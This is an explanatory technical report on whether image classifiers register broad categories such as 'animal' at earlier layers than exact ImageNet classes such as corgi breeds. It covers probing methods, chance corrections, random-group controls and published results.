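# Broad categories before exact classes: how image classifiers come to represent "animal" and "breed" across their layers

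## What it means for a layer to register an animal

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a corgi, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, should return "Pembroke", short for Pembroke Welsh corgi. The classifier computes the name from the pixels in many stages, called layers. A small vision transformer has a dozen blocks of layers, and ResNet152 has 152 layers. The classifier produces the name only at the end, but researchers can stop the calculation at any earlier point and look at the numbers.

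At some middle depth, a layer's numbers are often enough to tell that the picture shows an animal but not yet enough to tell the breed. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 ImageNet pictures through ResNet152. From layer 97 to layer 142, nearly all the pictures lay in two big clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artifacts (man-made things). Clusters for single classes formed only after that. The two big clusters matched the division into animals and artifacts only loosely, scoring 0.22 on an index where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means a perfect match.

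"Animal" may be readable at a layer where "Pembroke corgi" is not. "Animal" is a coarse category, a broad group of classes, as are "bird" and "dog". "Pembroke" is a fine class, one of the exact labels that the classifier learned to name. A layer holds a long list of numbers. "Animal" is readable there, and the layer registers an animal, if a readout, a procedure supplied by the researcher, can use those numbers to tell whether a picture shows an animal more accurately than guessing would. A successful readout shows that the information is present, but not that later layers depend on it, which is harder to establish.

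### From pixels to a name

The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are its activation. They are easiest to think of as a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or many thousands of dimensions. Two families of network produce these vectors in different ways.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a high number wherever its pattern occurs, and the next layer slides its own filters over those results, so deeper layers detect larger patterns built from simpler ones. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the middle of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. The four units that matter most for the class "strawberry" respond to red things, dotted things, things with bumps, and roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries do not activate the unit for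 red, and the network often misclassifies them. This suggests that the network represents a class as a combination of features, most of which other classes share.

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into equal square patches. In the common version with 16-pixel patches, a photograph 224 pixels on a side gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector, called an image token, and adds a code for the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. It starts out the same for every picture and gathers information as it passes through the network. In each block of the transformer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector therefore has the same number of entries at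 every depth, so a researcher can compare an early version of it directly with the final one.

At the end comes a matrix with one row for each class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row as a prototype of its class, the pattern whose presence in the class token counts in favour of that class. Multiplying the matrix E by the final class token x gives one score per class, the logits z = E·x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

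pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Convolutional networks also end by applying a matrix to their last activation. Some vision transformers have no class token and average the image tokens instead.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose "Pembroke" gets a logit of 12, "Cardigan" (the other breed of Welsh corgi) gets 10, and everything else is far below. The probabilities are then about 0.88 and 0.12. No row of the matrix stands for "corgi", "dog" or "animal", but the probability of each group is the sum of the probabilities of its classes, and here all three sums are practically 1. The output therefore leaves some doubt about the breed but practically no doubt that the image shows an animal. A middle layer could leave even more doubt about the breed while still registering an animal just as clearly.

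### Where the 1,000 classes come from

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together and links each noun to more general ones. The full collection covers 21,841 WordNet entries. Most papers use "ImageNet" to mean the subset made for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. Each picture has one label, and the organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

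That rule decides what a classifier can learn to name. Pembroke and Cardigan are the two types of corgi that ConceptNet's *en corgi (n)* lists, and both are ImageNet classes, as the class groupings in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) confirm. "Corgi" therefore cannot be a class, and neither can anything above it. In WordNet, as NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows, corgi sits directly under dog. Wn, a software library for browsing such databases, gives the rest of the way up:

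Pembroke → corgi → dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal

WordNet also files "dog" under "domestic animal", which is only one step below "animal", so there is a shorter path between the two. This means the hierarchy is not strictly a tree, although people usually call it one, and the number of steps between two categories is a poor measure of how far apart they are.

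Of the 1,000 classes, 398 are animals, according to *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022): 269 wild animals, 127 domestic breeds, and two extinct creatures, the trilobite and the triceratops. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog classes, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The often-quoted figure of 120 comes from a separate dog-breed task that ran beside the 2012 competition. There are so many dog classes because the organisers replaced 90 of the 1,000 classes with dog breeds that year. *Bugs in the Data* also counts 57 classes of wild birds, and the cock and the hen bring the bird total to 59.

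Doimo and colleagues report that the ImageNet hierarchy has seven top-level categories and that 95% of the pictures fall under two of them. Of those pictures, 55% show artifacts and 45% show animals. A test of "animal or not" on ImageNet is therefore very nearly a test of "animal or man-made thing", with few comparisons between animals and plants.

WordNet also groups classes by word meaning more than by appearance. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks built from ImageNet, criticizes WordNet for this and for having a dog branch 25 times larger than its cat branch. *BREEDS* uses a manually rearranged hierarchy that puts dog, cat and flower on the same level. A finding about "the coarse category" can therefore depend on which hierarchy the researcher used.

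Most of these classifiers never receive the label "animal". In training, a picture of a corgi is labeled "Pembroke", and "Cardigan" and "fire engine" count as equally wrong answers. Researchers add coarse labels afterwards by looking up the ancestors of each class. In a typical case, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) takes 55 broad WordNet entries, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and labels each picture with every entry that its class descends from. Yet when Alsallakh and colleagues sorted the errors of several networks that had not used the class hierarchy, more than 98% of the mistakes confused one natural object with another or one artifact with another. Stevens concludes more generally in *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, a short literature review, that vision models "naturally learn hierarchical structures".

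Some networks may be taught broad categories directly. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on networks trained from scratch on much coarser sets of labels. Several of the vision transformers that Vilas and colleagues studied were trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k allows one label to be an ancestor of another, so its labels can include broad categories. If "animal" appears early in such a model, the model may have had some direct training on that category.

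The labels are also unreliable. Luccioni and Rolnick asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation pictures of wild animals, and 12.3% had the wrong label. Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare species, show something else, mostly pet ferrets. About a fifth of the "cranes" are herons and egrets. These errors lower any score for the fine class but not the score for the coarse category, since a pet ferret is still an animal and a heron is still a bird. Pictures with several objects can lower both scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, who are relabelling the whole validation set, found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that a third of the pictures contain objects from more than one class, so a picture labelled as a piece of furniture may well also show a dog.

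### Three meanings of "before"

"The network sees the animal before the breed" can mean three things, and people slide from one to another easily.

Broad categories can come before exact classes in depth, which is the sense this report uses. In a trained network, a readout for the coarse category, such as "animal", succeeds at an earlier layer than a readout for the fine class, such as a breed.

The claim that broad categories come before exact classes can also be about training. A network begins with random weights and improves over many passes through the data, and it may learn to tell animals from artifacts in an early pass and breeds from one another in a late one. Alsallakh and colleagues saw the broad division in the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after a single pass. An order in training might help explain an order across layers, but it doesn't imply one. A network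 could learn broad categories first and still, once trained, have both broad categories and breeds readable at the same layer.

Or it can be about time, as in psychology, where an experimenter measures how many milliseconds a person needs to press a key for "animal" or for "corgi". An ordinary classifier has no comparable reaction time, because every picture passes through every layer, the amount of arithmetic is the same for a corgi and a fire engine, and no answer comes out until the end. Layer 97 runs before layer 142, but the time between them depends on the hardware.

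### Three explanations for an order in depth

Suppose the order in depth is real. It could still come about in quite different ways.

The network may use the coarse category to find the fine class, with middle layers computing something that amounts to "animal" and later layers using it to tell one breed from another. Doimo and colleagues lean toward this explanation, calling the ordering that starts with animals and artifacts "functional" and describing the intermediate concepts as required for constructing the final categories. But they only measured where pictures lie in each layer and altered nothing, so their results don't show that later layers use these concepts. If the explanation is right, erasing or reversing the "animal" information in a middle layer should make the network worse at naming breeds.

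All distinctions may instead sharpen together, with the coarse one merely easier to read. To answer "animal", a readout has to get one yes-or-no question right, but to answer "Pembroke", it has to rank that class above 999 rivals. Suppose a readout at some layer gets any single comparison between two options right 99.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would rank the right class above all 999 rivals for only about 37% of pictures, while still answering the yes-or-no question about animals correctly 99.9% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the 37% is only illustrative. Any readout that names the right breed also gets "animal" right, and so does one that mistakes every Pembroke for a Cardigan. This explanation doesn't require anything special about animals. Researchers therefore have to correct for the different odds of guessing correctly, and to check whether arbitrary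 groups of classes become readable just as early.

The remaining possibility is that an early readout picks up something that only correlates with animals, such as grass in the background, brown colours or the texture of fur. Early layers do contain features of this kind. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on thousands of hand-labelled features in three vision transformers, where colours and lines dominate the early layers and objects become prominent in the later ones. In GoogLeNet, Alsallakh and colleagues found that background helps to distinguish some groups, including fishes, and that shape and pose together distinguish birds, mammals and insects. Colour and some textures were poor markers because classes from unrelated groups share them. Pose can also mislead, because some units that respond to wheeled vehicles respond strongly to mammals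 too.

The line between a category and the features that often accompany it is blurry. Grass is not part of a corgi, and replacing the lawn with a kitchen floor would reveal whether a readout relied on it. Fur is harder to place because it is a texture but also a fair reason to say "animal", even though some animals, such as frogs, have none. ImageNet includes a "fur coat" class, and a readout that groups the coat with artifacts and the corgi with animals must be using something besides fur.

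## How to measure which category becomes readable first

Researchers take a trained classifier, try to read both a coarse category and a fine class from every layer, and record the depth at which each attempt starts to succeed. The test is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread, mostly because "animal" is much easier to guess than a breed.

### The procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the usual method. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout, so the measurement can't alter the thing it measures. The researcher runs a set of pictures through the network and saves every layer's activations to disk. (With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio got through about 100 pictures a second by running the network and about 6,000 by reading saved activations.) Each layer then gets a small classifier of its own, called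 a linear probe. For an activation h, the probe computes

softmax(W·h + b)

and training adjusts only W and b. The network's own last step is the same kind of calculation, so a probe amounts to an early attempt at that step. The training problem is convex, which means that it has no false optimum where training could get stuck, so an unlucky start can't explain a low score.

Alain and Bengio trained their probes on the original classes but pointed out that other labels would work too. To compare "animal" with "Pembroke", a researcher trains a coarse probe and a fine probe at every layer, both of the same kind and on the same pictures. The researcher then scores them on held-out pictures that neither the network nor the probes were trained on. The network has already fitted its training pictures, so scores on those would be inflated for the later layers.

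A single readout can also test for both the broad category and the exact class. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the exact classes at each layer, then counted how many of a group's pictures it assigned to any class in that group.

The first few layers of Inception v3, a convolutional network, produce a few million numbers per picture, so a single probe on them can take up several gigabytes. To reduce this, Alain and Bengio either averaged each filter's output over the picture or kept 1,000 numbers chosen at random. They acknowledged that keeping 1,000 wasn't quite fair, because some layers had 4,000 numbers to choose from and others had 426,320. Using fewer numbers probably hurts the fine readout more, since telling a thousand classes apart takes more numbers than telling two groups apart. That alone could make the coarse category seem to become readable earlier than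 it does.

### Correcting for chance

The remaining steps are to correct both scores for chance and compare the depths. The corrected score at a layer is

(accuracy − chance) / (final accuracy − chance)

where the final accuracy is what the same readout achieves at the last layer. A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means as good as at the end. The emergence depth is the first layer at which the corrected score reaches a stated share, such as one half. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, used nearly the same formula to follow a network through training. Their version compares epochs (passes through the training data), and putting layers in place of epochs gives the version here.

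Chance accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. With 55% artifacts and 45% animals, a readout that ignores the picture and guesses in those proportions is right 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. One that always answers "artifact" is right 55% of the time. Both figures fall with more groups. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorts the 1,000 classes into 11 groups, from 59 classes of birds to 172 of devices. Guessing in proportion would score 10.4%, and always answering "device" would score 17.2%. Chance accuracy is 0.1% for the fine classes.

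The baseline to subtract depends on the readout. A probe trained on coarse labels that learned nothing from the activations would tend to name the larger group every time, so 55% is the fairer baseline. If the coarse answer is translated from a fine answer, and the fine answers are random, 50.5% is closer.

Raw coarse accuracy has another flaw. Correct breeds push it up, and so do wrong ones that land in the right group by luck. If a readout names the right class a share *a* of the time and spreads its errors at random, its expected coarse accuracy is

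a + (1 − a) × S

where S is the sum of the squared group shares, 0.505 in the two-group case. A layer with only 8% fine accuracy would therefore score 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.505, or about 54%, on "animal or artifact" with no special information about animals.

Malashin and colleagues derived this formula and compared it with real networks. They used three groups, with 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else. Their ResNet-50 named the right class 79% of the time. From that, the formula predicts that it would get the right group 88.2% of the time if groups of those sizes were filled at random, and the measured figure was 87.6%. On the real groups the network scored 97.7%, so only about ten points came from its mistakes tending to fall inside the right group.

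### A worked example

The accuracies in this table are invented. Chance is 0.1% for the fine classes and 50.5% for the coarse groups. The last column gives the coarse accuracy we would expect from the fine accuracy alone if errors were random.

| Layer | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Fine, corrected | Coarse, corrected | Coarse accuracy expected from fine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 62% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 51.5% |
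| 2 | 8% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 92% | 0.31 | 0.86 | 62.9% |
| 4 | 60% | 97% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.1% |

At layer 2, for instance, the corrected coarse score is (80 − 50.5) / (99 − 50.5) = 0.61, and the corrected fine score is (8 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1) = 0.10. With a threshold of one half, the coarse category emerges at layer 2 and the fine class at layer 4, a gap of two layers.

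Dividing each accuracy by its final value without subtracting chance would make the coarse category appear readable at layer 1. Any other layer would pass the threshold too, because even blind guessing scores 50.5 / 99 = 0.51.

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and the baseline. At a threshold of 0.9, the coarse category emerges at layer 4 and the fine class at layer 5, so the gap is one layer. At 0.97, both emerge at layer 5 and there is no gap. If chance is taken as 55%, the coarse score at layer 2 drops to 0.57, and a threshold of 0.6 then gives a gap of one layer instead of two. A pair of emergence depths is therefore hard to interpret without the full curves.

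### Random groups

The random-group control tests whether arbitrary groups become readable as early as real ones. The researcher randomly assigns the classes to groups of the same sizes as the real ones, so Pembroke may share a group with fire engine, and repeats the measurement.

If the coarse answers are translated from fine answers, substituting the formula for expected coarse accuracy into the formula for the corrected score cancels the chance terms and leaves the fine accuracy divided by the final fine accuracy. Random groups should therefore emerge together with the fine classes, at layer 4 in the example. Malashin and colleagues found the equivalent during training: the corrected curves for random groups and fine classes coincided. ResNet-50 took 64 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on three random groups, but only 6 on the three real ones. The formula for expected accuracy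 fitted poorly at the very start of training, when the network's answers were very unevenly spread across classes. A probe on an early layer may also favour a few classes, so measuring accuracy on random groups is safer than calculating it from the formula.

Training a fresh probe on the random groups is a different test, and the most similar one comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they also trained probes on random tags, giving each word in the vocabulary the same tag wherever it appeared. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real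 task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random one, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

Hewitt and Liang also compared layers, as emergence depth does. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe relied more on recognising the word itself on the first layer. A small difference in accuracy between two layers therefore can't settle which one represents a category better.

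With images, the control task assigns random labels to classes instead of words, but it no longer isolates the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem in language. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. In an image classifier, the activations can already contain the random labels, which a control task is meant to rule out, because a random group is just a set of classes and late layers separate the classes. If each class has its own tight cluster, in a space with more dimensions than there are classes, a linear probe can learn practically any grouping. A high control score in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the probe is memorising. The more useful measure is how much earlier the real groups become readable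 than the random ones.

Shuffling labels picture by picture is a weaker check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did the equivalent for small sequence models, with ten shuffles, and the control probes stayed at chance, scoring between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes-or-no task. This check can expose a leak between training and test data or a wrong figure for chance, but it can't show whether "animal" is special, because it leaves nothing for a probe to learn.

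### Groups of matched number and difficulty

Random groups match the real groups in size, but the coarse and fine tasks still differ in the number of possible answers. A researcher can remove that difference by giving both tasks two options, "animal or artifact?" and "Pembroke or Cardigan?", with equal numbers of pictures for each option, so that chance accuracy is one half in both. The number of options seems to matter. When Malashin and colleagues used only animal pictures, ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy with two real groups and 48 epochs with eighteen.

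Some groups are also easier to classify than others for reasons unrelated to their breadth. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) sorts ImageNet's validation pictures by difficulty and puts 60% of the bird pictures in the "trivial" class and fewer than 5% in the "impossible" class. The two most lopsided groups are birds, and implements and containers. If "bird" becomes readable early, it may be because bird photographs are easy, so a fair comparison would use another group that the network ends up classifying about as well.

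A broad category can become readable late if its classes are grouped by meaning rather than appearance. *BREEDS* gives the example of WordNet's "covering", which includes both window shades and pajamas and shares 49 classes with "commodity". A late readout for "covering" would reflect WordNet's grouping more than how the network represents images.

### Easier routes to "animal"

Beating random groups is easy because animals share eyes, legs and often fur, while a random set of classes shares no such features. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a language model has trained on test questions, pairs a random-label task with the strongest classifier its method can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. The same pairing would suit images.

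The simplest surface classifier uses only colour statistics, such as how much green or brown a picture contains. If it scores 62% on "animal or artifact", the 62% at layer 1 in the worked example doesn't show that the network has done anything. How much colour helps depends on the groups. When Alsallakh and colleagues ran GoogLeNet on grayscale versions of the validation pictures, precision (the share of pictures placed in a group that belong there) fell most for food, by 60% for fruits and 67% for dishes.

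A linear probe on the raw pixels is the natural next baseline. No layer can contain information about a picture that the pixels lack. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as rows of computer code, which contains everything in the photograph, although nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. A pixel probe therefore shows how accurately a linear readout can classify pictures before the network has transformed them.

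Comparing a trained network with an untrained one that has the same layers but random weights separates what the network learned from what its architecture provides. The architecture's contribution can be large. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews similar findings from language models and concludes that scores on trained features should be compared with scores on random ones. Accuracy alone may not be enough for that comparison. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo.

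Backgrounds such as grass need their own control, because models can classify pictures accurately from the background alone, as *Noise or Signal* (2020) found. That paper uses ImageNet-9, which has nine broad categories, and pastes cut-out objects onto new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same the new background comes from a picture of the same category, and in Mixed-Rand from a random one. Both sets contain pasted pictures, so traces of the editing can't explain a difference between them. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) matches the pictures one to one, with the same object at the same size and position on both backgrounds. Comparing each layer's coarse score across these pairs would show how much it depends on the background. A random background can also mislead a readout, so *Inference Dynamics* adds a stricter version that keeps the object and neutralises the background.

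### Probe capacity and training data

An emergence depth depends on the probe as well as the layer. A probe with enough capacity and data could identify both "animal" and "Pembroke" from the pixels, and both depths would then be zero. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. One precaution is to repeat the measurement with a small nonlinear probe and check whether the gap between the two depths remains. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy. *Excess Separability* notes that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the information may be there in a form that no linear classifier can read.

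The fitting method also affects how well a probe performs. Malashin and colleagues found that probes fitted in one step by least squares did much worse on early layers than probes trained gradually, but they report that the choice didn't change their conclusions.

A coarse category might be readable at an earlier layer only because its probe had more training examples. Malashin and colleagues trained some of their probes on ten pictures per class, or 10,000 in all, which gives "Pembroke" ten examples and "animal" 3,980. Limiting "animal" to ten pictures would equalise the counts but leave out nearly all the kinds of animal. Another option is to train only on fine labels and convert each predicted class to its coarse category. On ResNet-18, this gave better coarse accuracy than training on coarse labels at every layer tested, with 73.2% against 70.4% at the earliest and 95.8% against 92.6%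 at the last. A study that trains only on coarse labels may therefore understate how early the coarse category is readable. A stricter test would hold out whole classes, training "animal" on 300 kinds and testing it on the other 98, to check that the probe can recognise kinds of animal it was not trained on.

### Averages and single images

Accuracy averaged over many pictures can show a coarse category emerging first even if no single picture goes from "some kind of animal" to the right breed. In an invented example with 100 pictures, 15 jump at layer 2 from pure guesswork to the right class. Another 40 jump at the same layer to a wrong class in the right group, such as Cardigan for a Pembroke, and stay there. The other 45 remain guesswork until layer 4, when they jump straight to the right class. At layer 2 the corrected coarse score is 0.55 and the corrected fine score is 0.25, and by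 layer 4 both are 1. By these averages, the coarse category emerges two layers earlier, even though every picture settled in a single jump. Leaving out the 40 pictures that never reach the right class removes the gap.

Real pictures differ widely at the same depth. Doimo and colleagues looked at each picture's nearest neighbours in layer 151 of ResNet152, one layer before the last. For some pictures nearly all the neighbours belonged to the picture's own class, and for others almost none did, so an average over all the pictures describes neither group.

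Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure a "prediction depth" for each picture. At each layer, they find the 30 training pictures whose activations are closest to the picture's and take the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this class matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer, whether or not that answer is correct. In their examples, typical-looking pictures reach this point as early as the input, while mislabelled or confusing ones reach it only at the last step.

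Computing a coarse and a fine prediction depth for every picture would show how many pictures pass through a coarse-only stage. If the coarse answer is derived from the fine one, it can never settle later, because once the breed is settled, so is "animal". It will often settle earlier by luck, since a random class at the layer before the breed settles has about an even chance of being in the right group. Random groups are therefore needed as a control here too. Taking separate coarse and fine votes among a picture's neighbours removes the built-in order, so the breed can settle first. For example, if 10 of a picture's 30 neighbours are Pembrokes and the other 20 are artifacts from 20 different classes, the fine vote gives "Pembroke" and the coarse vote gives "artifact".

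## Classifiers trained on each layer

Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio attached them to networks whose training was complete and taught them to predict each image's exact class. They reported results for every block of ResNet-50 but did not test broad categories.

### The exact class in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 consists mainly of 16 residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to the activation it receives. Alain and Bengio put a probe after every block and averaged each filter's output over the picture, so each probe received one number per filter. Later blocks have more filters, and the table groups the blocks by their number of filters. Its last column gives the corrected score from the previous section, calculated from the error rates.

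| Blocks | Numbers per picture | Probe error, first to last block of the group | Corrected score at the last block of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% | 0.17 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% | 0.35 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% | 0.71 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% | 1.00 |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by one point. The corrected score first passes 0.5 at block 11 and 0.9 at block 16. So the emergence depth of the exact class in this network ranges from two thirds of the way through to the end, depending on the threshold.

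The last probes received eight times as many numbers as the first ones, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason their error was lower. The error still falls by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where the number stays at 1,024, and it didn't improve when the number doubled from 512 to 1,024. The 99% error of the probe on the input picture is harder to interpret. If Alain and Bengio averaged the picture in the same way, that probe received only three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue, which makes it a much weaker baseline than a probe on all the pixels.

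Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regular the improvement was, because the training objective only measures how well the last layer separates the classes. They call the pattern "greedy" because each block makes the classes a little easier to separate, and none seems to do preparatory work that helps only later.

The probe on the first block named the exact class for 6% of pictures. If that block held only whether a picture shows an animal or an artifact, the probe could only guess among the classes in the right group, and it would be right for 0.2%. Some information about exact classes is therefore readable from the start, which rules out the strictest version of the coarse-first idea. "Animal before breed" can only mean that the coarse category is further developed than the exact class at a given depth.

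### Broad groups in the early layers

In 2017, Alsallakh and colleagues extended the comparison to broad categories. They scored the exact-class readout described in the previous section by its group-level recall, the share of a group's pictures that it places anywhere in the group. They report that early layers separate high-level groups almost as well as the output layer does, but that finer groups need features from deeper layers. AlexNet, for example, could tell dogs from everything else but often confused one kind of dog with another. They redesigned AlexNet based on this result.

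The strength of this result is hard to judge. The paper describes it in two sentences and gives no figures for individual layers, so readers can't calculate an emergence depth from it. Recall alone can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that labels every picture a natural object has perfect recall for natural objects, and only its precision would reflect the false positives.

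A classifier that has learned nothing would still reach 50% recall by chance for a group with half the classes, such as natural objects, but only about 12% for the 118 dog classes. High recall for dogs in an early layer would therefore be much better evidence of learning than high recall for natural objects. Alsallakh and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a comparison with random groups.

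GoogLeNet is deeper than AlexNet and better at telling similar classes apart, but it does worse on a few classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". Classifying those pictures from GoogLeNet's intermediate layers was more accurate than classifying them at its output. This doesn't fit a simple order from broad to exact, because a ping-pong ball is as exact a class as a Pembroke, though it is visually simple. Perhaps the depth at which a class is best recognized depends on its visual complexity, and broad categories come early only when they are visually simple.

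Malashin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early layers. They wanted to explain why networks learn broad categories early in training. Early layers settle into their final form sooner than late ones, which would explain the early learning if broad categories needed only early-layer features. To test this, they probed ResNet-50 at several stages of training, both for the 1,000 classes and for three broad groups of those classes. Higher layers gave better accuracy on both. No intermediate layer came close to the higher layers on the broad groups in any of their experiments, and they did not conclude that the first layers contain enough information to recognise those groups.

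A second measurement, comparing the distances between classes in each layer with the distances between the same classes in WordNet, gave a consistent result. The correlation peaked at 0.6 in the top layers midway through training and was consistently lower in the bottom layers.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams used different networks and "close to the output layer" is a loose standard. Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-18 probes had a coarse accuracy of 73.2% at the earliest layer tested and 95.8% at the last. These figures are probably for the same three groups, since the finished ResNet-18 scores 96.3% on them. Guessing in proportion to the group sizes would score 43.7%, and correcting for that gives the earliest layer a coarse score of 0.57. With the stricter baseline of always answering "artifact", the corrected score is 0.48.

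Malashin and colleagues stress that the earliest layer scores more than 20 points below the last, but it is also already about halfway from chance to the last layer's accuracy. Exact-class accuracy alone is unlikely to explain this. A probe whose errors fell at random would need to name the exact class for about 52% of pictures to reach 73.2% on the groups, and Alain and Bengio's probe on the first block of ResNet-50, a larger network, reached only 6%. Early mistakes must therefore fall inside the right group far more often than they would by chance, though the shared feature could be either being an animal or just having a brown, furry texture on a green background.

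In these results, the coarse category becomes identifiable at earlier layers than the exact class. No published figures support the stronger claim that early layers distinguish broad groups nearly as well as the output does, and some are evidence against it.

### A network trained without class labels

Unlike the networks described so far, which learned from labels, self-supervised networks learn from pictures alone, and the order across their layers looks different. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) used a method called VICReg, which makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, blurring or changing the colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar activations. A network could do this by giving every picture the same activation, so a second part of the objective keeps the activations varied.

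The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The "fish" superclass contains aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout. The network had ten residual blocks of equal width, so later probes did not receive more filters than earlier ones. At each layer, the researchers trained one linear probe for the 100 classes and another for the 20 superclasses, and they repeated this at several points in the network's training.

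Accuracy generally rose with depth for both the superclasses and the 100 classes. But accuracy on the 100 classes peaked before the last layers, and the ratio of superclass accuracy to class accuracy rose in the deeper layers. The results appear as curves, without a list of accuracies by layer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The ratio of superclass accuracy to class accuracy rose in the deeper layers of this network. This is informative because the ratio should tend to fall as probes improve with depth. A blind guess is right 5% of the time for superclasses and 1% for classes, a ratio of five, while two perfect probes would have a ratio of one.

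These late layers did not specialise in exact classes, contrary to a coarse-first account. The training method may explain this. A supervised classifier has to separate a trout from a shark at its last layer or lose accuracy. VICReg does not require that separation. It also treats a recoloured copy of an image as equivalent to the original, which discourages the network from relying on colour, and colour might be what distinguishes some pairs of classes. This explanation is a guess, because Ben-Shaul and colleagues did not test which details the last layers lose.

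Their results also don't show that the exact classes became readable first, since the superclass probe could be well ahead in the early layers and still gain more in the late ones. Emergence depth can mislead here because it measures each readout against its score at the last layer. In an invented example, three layers have fine accuracies of 40%, 52% and 48%, and coarse accuracies of 48%, 61% and 66%. With a threshold of 0.8, the fine class emerges at layer 1 and the coarse category at layer 2, but only because the fine score drops at the last layer. Measured against the best layer, both emerge at layer 2. The best layer is therefore the better reference when probing a self-supervised network.

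Ben-Shaul and colleagues included a control with arbitrary labels, in a network with five blocks. They took a separate ResNet-18 at different stages of training and used its answers as labels. An untrained ResNet-18 gives consistent but meaningless answers, and a trained one gives nearly the true classes. Deeper layers scored higher on every version of the labels, and the gap between them and early layers widened as the labels became more meaningful. Depth therefore seems to help more with meaningful categories than with arbitrary ones. The comparison of coarse and fine labels still lacks a control that uses 20 random groups of five classes in place of the 20 real superclasses.

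They also found that in the first few layers, the network with five blocks separated both classes and superclasses better than the network with ten. A given layer number therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed stage of processing, and a longer network may spread the same work over more layers. Comparisons between networks should at least use each layer's position as a fraction of total depth, though even that assumes every stage of processing lengthens in proportion to the network.

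### When the last layers get worse

A middle layer can beat the last one in networks trained with labels, as well as in self-supervised ones, when the test pictures differ from the training pictures (distribution shift). Many probing studies test a network on a new dataset, so if the fine-class score drops in the last layers, this may be due more to the new pictures than to the classes being fine.

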